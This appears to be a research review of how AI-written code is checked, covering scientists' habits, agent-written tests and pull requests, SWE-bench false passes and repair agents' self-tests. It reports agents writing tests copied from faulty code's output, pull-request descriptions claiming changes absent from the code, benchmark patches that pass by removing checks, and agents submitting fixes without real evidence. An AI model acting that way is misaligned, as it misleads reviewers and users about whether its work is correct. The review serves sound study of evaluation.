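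Respondents also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their evaluation of the result. Their confidence was not reliably related to the checks they described. People who had read the code or looked at a plot were slightly more confident than the rest, but the differences were not statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Confidence was also almost unrelated to the number of checks (a correlation of 0.05). It correlated more strongly, though still modestly, with confidence in the AI tool (0.33) and confidence in doing the task without it (0.30). More experienced programmers were more confident in their evaluations, but they did not describe more checks or noticeably different ones.

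O'Brien and colleagues consider it possible that the scientists trusted the tool instead of checking it. They also point out that short written answers are a crude record of what people did, so the study could have missed a real connection between checks and confidence. Either way, a scientist's confidence in a piece of AI-written code is a poor guide to how thoroughly they checked it.

An earlier study, *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025), compared what 14 scientists at a research university said in interviews to logs of their conversations with AI tools. The most common check was again to run the code and look at the output. Some participants checked code by accepting the model's own explanation of it, without consulting the documentation or any other outside source. Most were confident that they would catch errors, but the logs contained several cases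 in which the model had introduced behaviour that the scientist had not intended and that could have affected the science. With 14 participants, the study shows that such failures occur but not how often.

People can miss errors even when they look at the right output. O'Brien cites a study by Ragavan and colleagues in which people used ordinary language to program calculations on spreadsheet data. One user accepted a table of summary statistics because it had the right shape, although the numbers were wrong. However, a study by Gu and colleagues found that quick looks at shape and column names worked for analysts checking AI-generated analyses. The two findings are compatible because a glance at a table's shape will catch a missing column but not a wrong average.

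In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave participants security-related programming tasks and let some use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model. Participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Running the code would seldom have corrected that belief, because a program with a security hole usually works normally until somebody attacks it.

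A later experiment, *Lost at C* (2023) by Sandoval and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. Fifty-eight student programmers wrote a shopping-list program in C, and those with AI help produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the control group's. The task was different and concerned memory errors in a single language, so this was not a replication. Both experiments used Codex-era models, so their error rates cannot be applied to 2026 assistants.

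### When running the code is good evidence

Running a program is still a sensible first check. It takes little effort, and a script that crashes on the data it is supposed to process needs fixing. Miranda-Pena and colleagues report that 73.1% of Claude 3's programs for data-science problems ran and 42.7% were right, so seeing one run would have raised the probability that it was right from 42.7% to 58.4%. That is a useful gain, but if a researcher had checked nothing else, about four in ten of the programs they accepted would have been wrong.

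For some tasks, there is little to check beyond the output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if a researcher asks for thicker lines on a plot, looking at the plot may be exactly the right check, because the request is about its appearance. A bug fix is harder to judge by its output. The error message may be gone after a clean run only because the new code skips the data that caused it. In data handling, a successful run is weak evidence that the code is correct, because the usual mistakes produce a table that looks normal.

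Domain knowledge can give a researcher an expected result to compare with the output, which running the code alone does not. This makes the check stronger only if the researcher expects something that the mistake would change. Suppose a medical study has 200 patients and a file of 260 laboratory results, because some patients came twice. A script joins the patient records to the results and calculates the patients' average age. It runs without an error and gives 58 instead of the correct 55, because it counted some patients twice. A doctor who knows roughly how old such patients are would accept either number, but a researcher who remembers that the study has 200 patients can find the mistake by checking the joined table and seeing 260 rows.

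Several of the survey's respondents judged generated code by its output. One made two small data files for which the answer was easy to work out, and ran the code on them. Others checked that a matrix that should be symmetric was symmetric, or calculated a few electric-current balances by hand. O'Brien and colleagues think whether the evidence comes from outside the exchange between the person and the AI tool is a more useful distinction than whether the testing is formal or informal. A hand calculation counts as outside evidence, unlike the model's own explanation.

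Scientists often run a program to find an answer that nobody knows in advance. A simulation may still have a simple case with a known solution, and a new statistical script can be tried on an old data set whose result is established. O'Brien and colleagues propose that AI tools should offer such cases by default, for example by producing a small data set with the code and showing the researcher what the code does to it. They have not tested whether this would catch more errors. The researcher would still have to work out the correct result for the small data set, because the model could repeat a mistake from the code in its expected answer.

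## Tests in pull requests written by AI agents, and how reviewers read them

Few of the scientists in the survey wrote automated tests for AI-generated code, but coding agents often do. Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 2,168 software projects in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* In 2025, 23% of the agents' commits (saved sets of changes) added or changed test files, compared with 13% of other commits.

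An agent often submits its work as a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to merge a set of changes into the shared code. A reviewer sees a description of the change, a diff that marks every added and deleted line, including any new tests, and a status line that shows whether the project's automated checks passed. The maintainers can then merge the request, ask for revisions or close it. The agent usually writes the code, the tests and the description, so a passing status depends partly on tests the agent wrote for its own code.

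### What the added tests check

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) studied how often tests in agent-written pull requests contain an explicit oracle. They took 33,596 pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. Five agents wrote these requests between December 2024 and July 2025 for 2,807 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. For each test file in each request, the team combined all the agent's edits into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. A program then searched the added lines for the assertion commands of common testing tools and sorted the patches into eight categories. Most examples below use the parcel-pricing function from the discussion of mutation testing.

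| Strongest check in the patch | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | Weak | `shipping_price(12)` |
| A result exists | Weak | `assert shipping_price(12) is not None` |
| Something is true or false | Weak | `assertTrue(is_heavy(parcel))` |
| The code called a stand-in object | Weak | `courier.book.assert_called_once()` |
| Output matches a saved copy | Weak | `expect(label).toMatchSnapshot()` |
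| A value is equal to, above or below another | Strong | `assert shipping_price(12) == 8` |
| An error, a type or an item in a list | Strong | `with raises(ValueError): shipping_price(-1)` |
| Two or more kinds of strong check | Strong | The two previous examples together |

By this count, 80.2% of the patches were weak. The count can include patches to tests that do check something, because the program read only the added lines. A patch that gives an existing test one more input contains no assertion, even if the test already has one. Newly created files avoid this problem because the patch is the whole file. Among those, the strong share ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Anthropic's Claude Code. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure depends heavily on how that one agent performed in 2025.

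In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev. In Python test files, they rated 85.4% of the assertions from agents' pull requests as strong, compared with 88.1% from human developers' pull requests. Their result is very different from the other study's, but the two hardly conflict, because they counted assertions instead of patches. A file with no assertions adds nothing to their total, but counts as a weak patch in the other study. Jhanglani and colleagues also read whole files, including tests that were there before the agent's change, and rated some true-or-false checks as strong. Their comparison suggests that the assertions agents do write are much like those people write.

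Neither team ran the tests to see which bugs they catch, and neither method can tell whether an assertion expects the right answer. The line `assert shipping_price(10) == 8` counts as strong, although the correct price for a 10 kg parcel is 5 euros. An assertion can also be correct but check too little. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a version of `less`, a program for reading text files, that agents wrote along with its tests. Eleven of its command-line options did nothing, because the program recorded the user's choice and then ignored it. These defects survived four rounds of auditing and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. A test could use a standard equality check and still pass if it only checked that the program had recorded the option.

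Counting assertions is more useful for finding bad tests than for confirming good ones. Banik and colleagues suggest that projects automatically flag new test files without assertions. If a file is full of equality checks, somebody still has to compare the expected values with the specification, or at least run the tests on the old, buggy code to see whether they fail.

### Why an agent's tests can agree with wrong code

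An agent can work out a test's expected value from the task description, or it can run the code and copy the output. A test written the second way will pass even if the code is wrong. Suppose an agent writes `weight >= 10` instead of `weight > 10` in the parcel function, a bug that only a test at exactly 10 kg can expose. If the agent copies that test's expected value from the code's output, the test will pass with the bug in place and fail when a developer corrects the function. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code and covers it, so anyone who judges tests by passing and coverage will reward it.

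*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much worse a model's tests become after it has seen faulty code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to Python tasks from three benchmarks. From the solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, the team dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and chose the hardest remaining one for each task. The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, from the faulty code alone, or from both. A bug counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

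Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the bugs. When the faulty code came earlier in the same conversation, as it would in an ordinary session with a coding agent, the tests detected about 14%. Giving a model both the description and the code was only 1.9 percentage points better than giving it the code alone, a difference that could be due to chance, so the models seem to have relied mainly on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason step by step or to question their own tests did not bring detection back up to the level reached with the description alone.

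Neither coverage nor the number of tests would have revealed the difference. Both kinds of test ran more than 95% of the lines on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when asked to question its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more bugs. In many cases, tests written from the description reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others did. Konstantinou and colleagues therefore suspect that the other tests had worse expected values, although they did not check those values directly.

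The team selected bugs that were hard to find, so the 14% and 25% are not general catch rates. For bugs like these, a pass from either kind of test is weak evidence that the code is correct. If the code had an even chance of being correct, and the tests always passed on correct code and failed only when they detected the bug, a pass would raise that chance to 54% for tests written after the code and 57% for tests written from the description. Starting a fresh session to write the tests seems worth the small effort, but the tests would still miss most of these bugs.

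Newer agents also make mistakes when they write checks from a specification. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, wrote checks for 291 tasks from plain-language specifications. Depending on the agent, the checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected a correct program on 15% to 27%. An agent that trusts its own check when it wrongly rejects a program may change code that was correct.

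### Tests that use mocks

Many programs depend on something that is awkward to use in a test, such as a bank's payment service. Programmers then replace it with a mock, a stand-in object that gives whatever replies the test's author has scripted. Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, give the example of a function that asks a bank to authorise a payment. If the bank does not answer, the function tries again, up to three attempts in all. In Python, a test for it could look like this:

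```python
bank = Mock()
bank.authorize.side_effect = [TimeoutError(), True, True]

assert charge(bank, "card-001", 150.0)
assert bank.authorize.call_count == 2
```

The second line makes the first attempt time out and later ones succeed. A correct function stops after the second attempt, but a faulty one sends a third request even though the bank has already approved the payment. Both return `True`, so only the last line catches the fault. Banik and colleagues rate patches that only check calls to mocks as weak, although here a check of that kind finds the bug. Even if they rated both the mock and the saved-copy categories as strong, their 80.2% would fall by less than one percentage point.

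A mock can also hide a fault, because the test's author chooses the replies. Suppose the real bank answers a refused card with an error code, but the author assumed it would return `False`. The function can then pass every test and still fail when a real card is refused.

To find out how well AI systems write such tests, Ning and colleagues took 165 test suites and removed the mocks, the scripted replies and the assertions about calls. They then asked six models and three coding agents to fill the gaps. The agents could run the tests and had five minutes per suite. Some ran out of time, but of the test cases they delivered, more than 99% passed in Java and all passed in Python.

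But the passing tests often differed from the reference tests. In Python, 48% of the agents' assertions about calls matched one in the reference, compared with an average of 77% for the six models, which wrote their answers in one go and could not run anything. In Java, the agents did slightly better than the models, at 76% and 70%. All three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working methods. An assertion that differs from the reference may also be valid, and the agents could not see the code that the mocks replaced. But when the agents had more time, more of their tests passed without coming any closer to the reference. Running the tests shows an agent whether they pass, but not whether a mock's scripted reply is realistic.

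Hora and Robbes found that 36% of the agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits that touched tests. Much of this gap seems to reflect which projects use agents. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else, which the team calls a small effect. In projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. Hora and Robbes counted mocks without judging whether the real object would have worked as well, so their figures cannot show that agents overuse mocks.

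### Who reviews the changes, and what they ask for

A careful reviewer could notice a wrong expected value or an unrealistic mock. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted the recorded reviews for an AIDev sample of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had reviews only from AI agents, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

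These records are a rough measure of human attention. A maintainer can read a change closely and merge it without commenting. On the other hand, 28% of the comments people left were instructions to an agent, such as fixing a failing check, and the comments classed as human review include some as short as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

Agents' pull requests seem to get about as much human attention as human developers' do. In projects that had both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human developers'. But among pull requests with at least one review, only 8% of the agents' were reviewed by people without any AI involvement, compared with 25% of the human developers'.

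In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 reviewers from 31 countries the same questions about what evidence they want for changes written by people and for changes written mainly by AI.

| Respondents who said they would | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Run or inspect tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
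| Approve mainly because they had reasoned through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they could not verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Respondents would look at tests more often when the code came from an AI system, but fewer would rely on them to approve the change. This makes sense if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. In their comments, 25 respondents complained of weak or misleading evidence, including shallow tests and overconfident explanations.

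Before reviewing an AI-written change, 47.7% of survey respondents wanted a clear statement of its intent and constraints, and 35.6% wanted a summary of which parts AI had generated, compared with 11.7% for human-written changes. About a third (33.9%) wanted someone to declare that they could explain and maintain the code, twice the share for human-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that respondents were more willing to review an AI-written change if it was limited in scope and came with validation beyond the project's automated checks.

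Reviewers may be less strict in practice than they report. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision to a piece of code. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

### Descriptions that do not match the code

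Reviewers short of time may rely on the description of the change. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 closed pull requests from AIDev. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned were among those changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. For example, a description would lose points if it mentioned new tests but no test file had changed.

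The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The share was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. These figures are only rough estimates of how often descriptions mislead. The score found just 55% of the mismatched descriptions in a sample of 600 that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. It would also miss a false claim that the code handles empty input correctly, because the length, file types and wording could all look normal.

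Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 descriptions that they had judged partly or wholly mismatched. Of these, 45.4% described changes that were not in the code, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholder or boilerplate text.

Maintainers merged 115 of the 406 pull requests flagged for badly mismatched descriptions (28.3%) and 80.0% of the others. This difference is weak evidence that maintainers usually notice a false description, because 234 of the flagged requests came from Copilot, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Some were probably unfinished attempts that nobody would have merged under any description. Without Copilot, the merge rates are about 62% for flagged requests and just over 82% for the rest. A gap remained when Gong and colleagues adjusted for the agent, the size of the change and the type of task. They advise reviewers to check that the diff is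 not empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]", for work in progress.

### Whether stronger tests help a change get merged

In the raw figures from Banik and colleagues, maintainers merged 72.6% of the pull requests in which every test patch was weak, but only 59.7% of those with a patch that combined two or more kinds of strong check. This is the opposite of what we would expect if maintainers read the tests closely.

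However, the pull requests with stronger tests also added 4.2 times as much code, drew 2.4 times as much review activity and went to projects with 3.8 times as many stars. In the data that Gong and colleagues used, maintainers merged about 87% of Codex's pull requests and 58% of Devin's, although Devin's tests tended to have stronger checks. Combining the agents' results can therefore make it look as if weak tests help a pull request get merged. Among Claude Code's pull requests, maintainers merged 62% of those with the strongest tests and 52% of those with weak tests. For Copilot, the rates were 49% and 44%.

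Banik and colleagues then adjusted for the agent, the size of the change, the project's popularity, the type of task and the programming language. After this adjustment, pull requests with two or more kinds of strong check had 1.28 times the odds of being merged. That is the difference between a 72.6% chance and a chance of about 77%. This link could exist even if maintainers never read the assertions, because a developer who asks an agent for thorough tests may also describe the task more clearly and get better code.

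## Benchmark tests taken as proof that a bug was fixed

Maintainers can read a pull request before they merge it, but benchmarks for coding agents usually judge fixes by tests alone, because reading thousands of patches would take too long. Researchers who built automatic repair tools also relied on tests alone before language models could fix bugs. In 2015, two teams examined the patches that had passed those tests.

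### Plausible patches and correct ones

GenProg, a well-known early repair tool, takes a buggy program and a test suite with at least one failing test. It deletes statements or copies them from elsewhere in the program, favours the versions that pass more tests, and stops when a version passes them all or time runs out. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs such as PHP, Python and Wireshark. At the time, according to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers judged such tools by how many patches passed the tests and seldom by whether the patches were correct.

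Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite. A correct patch must also remove the defect. They checked the published patches of GenProg and two similar tools.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
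|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Many of the reported fixes were not even plausible, because the test scripts checked too little. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only the program's exit code, not the image. The exit code is 0 when a program finishes without reporting an error. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and GenProg's software counted the crash as a pass.

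Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only deleted functionality. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The test suite covered a case where the check fired when it shouldn't, but none where it needed to fire. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality, to see how far deletion alone would go. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many of each as any of the other tools.

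They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests that exposed those too, it produced no patches. The better tests kept wrong patches from passing, but the tool still could not find correct ones.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same problem with a second set of tests. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory course. Each program had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated the other from a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair (under its other name, TrpAutoRepair) searched for patches that passed the instructor's tests. The median patch passed only 75% of the generated tests. When a program already passed most of its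 tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix it.

Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, because the patches fit the tests used to build them better than the task itself. The students' own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the students. The students never saw the instructor's tests, only how many their programs had passed. The programs were 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure may not apply to larger software.

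### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that tests language models on bug repair. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged requests that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and changed the project's tests. They then ran each request's tests on the code before and after the change, and kept only the requests where at least one test failed before and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 tasks.

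SWE-bench gives the model the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and the model has to produce a patch. The patch is then tested with fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, and pass-to-pass tests, which are regression tests that already passed and must still pass. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes all of them.

Suppose the parcel function from earlier contains the bug `weight >= 10`, which overcharges a parcel of exactly 10 kg. The test `assert shipping_price(10) == 5` is fail-to-pass, and tests at 4 kg and 12 kg are pass-to-pass. The function passes all three tests if the line is changed to `weight > 10`. It also passes them if the line is changed to `weight > 11`, which undercharges a parcel of 11 kg.

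A fail-to-pass test fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code, so a patch that does nothing cannot pass it. But 60% of the tasks have only one such test. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works.

The grading tests are hidden from the agent. It may write and run its own tests as it works, but they don't count towards the score. GenProg could try one patch after another until the tests passed, whereas an agent on SWE-bench has to submit its patch without knowing whether it will pass the grading tests.

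### Wrong patches that passed SWE-bench

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) gave an early count of undeserved passes. It compared 251 passing patches from SWE-Agent with GPT-4, then at the top of the leaderboard, to the developers' own patches. It attributed 78 of the passes (31.08%) to weak tests: 32 patches were wrong, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the developers' fix.

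For another 82 (32.67%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution. These are not false passes, because a copied patch can be perfectly correct, but they don't show that the model could have found the fix by itself. Leaving out both groups reduces the score from 12.47% to 3.97%, or 91 of the 2,294 tasks. (The paper also gives 5.49% in one place, which does not fit its own counts.)

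At least one of these judgements looks doubtful. One issue in the web framework Django was a request for a way to go through an ordered set backwards. Aleithan and colleagues counted the model's patch as wrong because it reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the developers reversed the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python also yields only its keys, so the two patches may well behave identically.

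Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, both read and ran passing patches by three later systems on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 developers. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

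They then had a language model write tests to expose differences between each passing patch and the developers' patch. Of the passing patches, 29.6% behaved differently from the developers'. Because a difference is not necessarily a fault, they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. They extrapolate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that counting them as correct raised the systems' scores by around six percentage points.

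One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's deletions. With automatic evaluation switched off, the algebra library SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user tried to create the point (1, 2), which has none. The developers fixed the check for imaginary parts. The generated patch instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests because none of them tried such a point.

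On the same 500-task subset, Aleithan and colleagues had judged 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) wrong or incomplete. The two teams studied different systems, and the 11% is based only on patches that Wang and colleagues were sure about, so the true rate could lie between the two figures. At either rate, passing the tests is far better evidence of a correct fix than it was for GenProg, which produced a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 bugs for which it had a plausible patch.

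### Passing patches that maintainers would not merge

A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers review 296 AI-written pull requests for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The pull requests covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

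The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub and either accepted it or asked for changes, without knowing which patches came from AI models. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They accepted only about 68% of these, so a rejection in this study does not prove that a patch was unfit to merge. They accepted between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. To adjust for the rejected human patches, METR divides every acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

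Adjusted benchmark scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the patches than when tests did. METR calculated its margin of error as if the 68% were exact. Because that figure comes from only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap at roughly 15 to 30 points.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons are functional faults, so only those rejections show that a faulty patch passed the tests. METR's "half" is therefore not an estimate of how many passing patches left the bug in place, although The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors.

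The mix of problems that maintainers found in passing patches differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that had not solved the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests. METR also estimated how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates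 are rough because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR also expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no automated checks to consult and may have recognised some of the human patches. The study covers three of the benchmark's 12 projects and no model from 2026. It also found that acceptance by maintainers rose more slowly over time than test scores, but that result is weak. The difference is no longer statistically significant if one counts only models that were the best available at release.

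### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: some tests reject correct solutions, and models have been trained on some of the solutions.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the audited tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The share of flawed tasks is probably lower among the other 362, since o3 solved those consistently.

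In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make the tool Pyreverse read Python's type declarations. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. The description of a SymPy task covered one problem with a function, but the tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

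The audit was very unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because it left out tasks that o3 appeared to solve consistently. Those would include any task where a weak test passed o3's wrong patches every time. The 59.4% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many passes were undeserved.

METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's findings. METR did not choose the patches at random, and OpenAI's reviewers assessed whether the tests could reject a correct solution, not whether a particular failed patch was correct, and a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

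The second reason, exposure in training, limits what a pass shows about the model's ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. When tests require a name that nobody could guess, memory may be the only way to pass. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of original fixes from memory. A remembered fix may repair the bug, but it is weak evidence that the model could repair a bug it has never seen.

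### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI, as a replacement. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

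This time, OpenAI counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Its engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the automated filter that picked 286 tasks for closer review relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that passes every attempt produces no such records.

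The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied the fix from the project's commit history. The research group Epoch AI's page on the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

Some newer benchmarks require more than passing tests. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers helped write criteria for whether they would merge a solution. A solution that misses an essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These percentages are average scores, not the share of solutions a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin.

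Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. To find false passes, the auditors would also have to examine patches that passed, as METR and Wang et al. did.

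## Repair agents whose passing tests did not test the bug

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, give the example of a coding agent that has to fix a date-formatting function. The function handles locales wrongly, so a German user might see an English month name. The agent edits the function and then writes a test that checks whether the output is text. The test passes, but it would also have passed before the edit, because the function returned text all along. In Python, the agent's test and a more useful one might look like this:

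```python
assert isinstance(format_date(day, "de"), str)   # passes with or without the bug
assert format_date(day, "de") == "5. März 2026"  # fails until the bug is fixed
```

SWE-bench hides its grading tests, so an agent depends on self-tests, which are tests it chooses or writes to check its own work. Benchmarks grade only the final patch, so nobody had measured how often a passing self-test could have detected the bug.

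### Running the agent's test on three versions of the code

Xu and Wu's software records every command the agent runs after its first change to the program. It keeps the commands that check something, such as a run of the project's tests or a script the agent wrote, and saves all the files as they were when each check ran. It then separates the agent's changes to the tests, including any helper files and sample data, from those to the program.

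Next, the software adds only the agent's test changes to three versions of the program: the original buggy code, the agent's code at that moment, and the developer's fix. It then repeats the agent's command on each. In the date example, the test for text would pass on all three versions. The test for the German month name would fail on the buggy code, pass on the developer's fix, and pass on the agent's code if the agent had fixed the bug. If the agent only ran an existing test, there are no test changes to add, so the software just repeats the command on each version.

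Some test results provide no evidence about the bug. For example, if a test uses a function that the agent created as part of its fix, the test crashes on the buggy code because that function is missing. Xu and Wu set such cases aside, along with checks that passed for the agent but failed when the software repeated them on the same code.

They applied the method to gpt-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, on 110 tasks from 64 projects. Half the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, whose issues date from after the model's training cutoff. The 643 completed runs produced 3,730 checks. Of these, 797 did not pass on the agent's code, and 385 were unstable or could not be compared. The table sorts the remaining 2,548.

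| Result on the buggy code | Result on the developer's fix | Role of the check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Bug-discriminating, and agrees with the developer's fix | 1,007 | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | Candidate-specific: detects the bug, but rejects the developer's fix | 370 | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | Regression-only | 1,141 | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | Misleading | 30 | 1.2% |

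In total, 46.0% of these checks also passed on the buggy code, so they did not detect the bug. Most were regression-only, which is a problem only when an agent has no other evidence. In 23.8% of the runs where the experimenters sent the agent no messages about its tests, the agent submitted a patch when every comparable check that had passed would also have passed on the buggy code. Xu and Wu call this "evidence-inadequate closure". In 72.9% of the runs, the agent had at least one check that failed on the buggy code.

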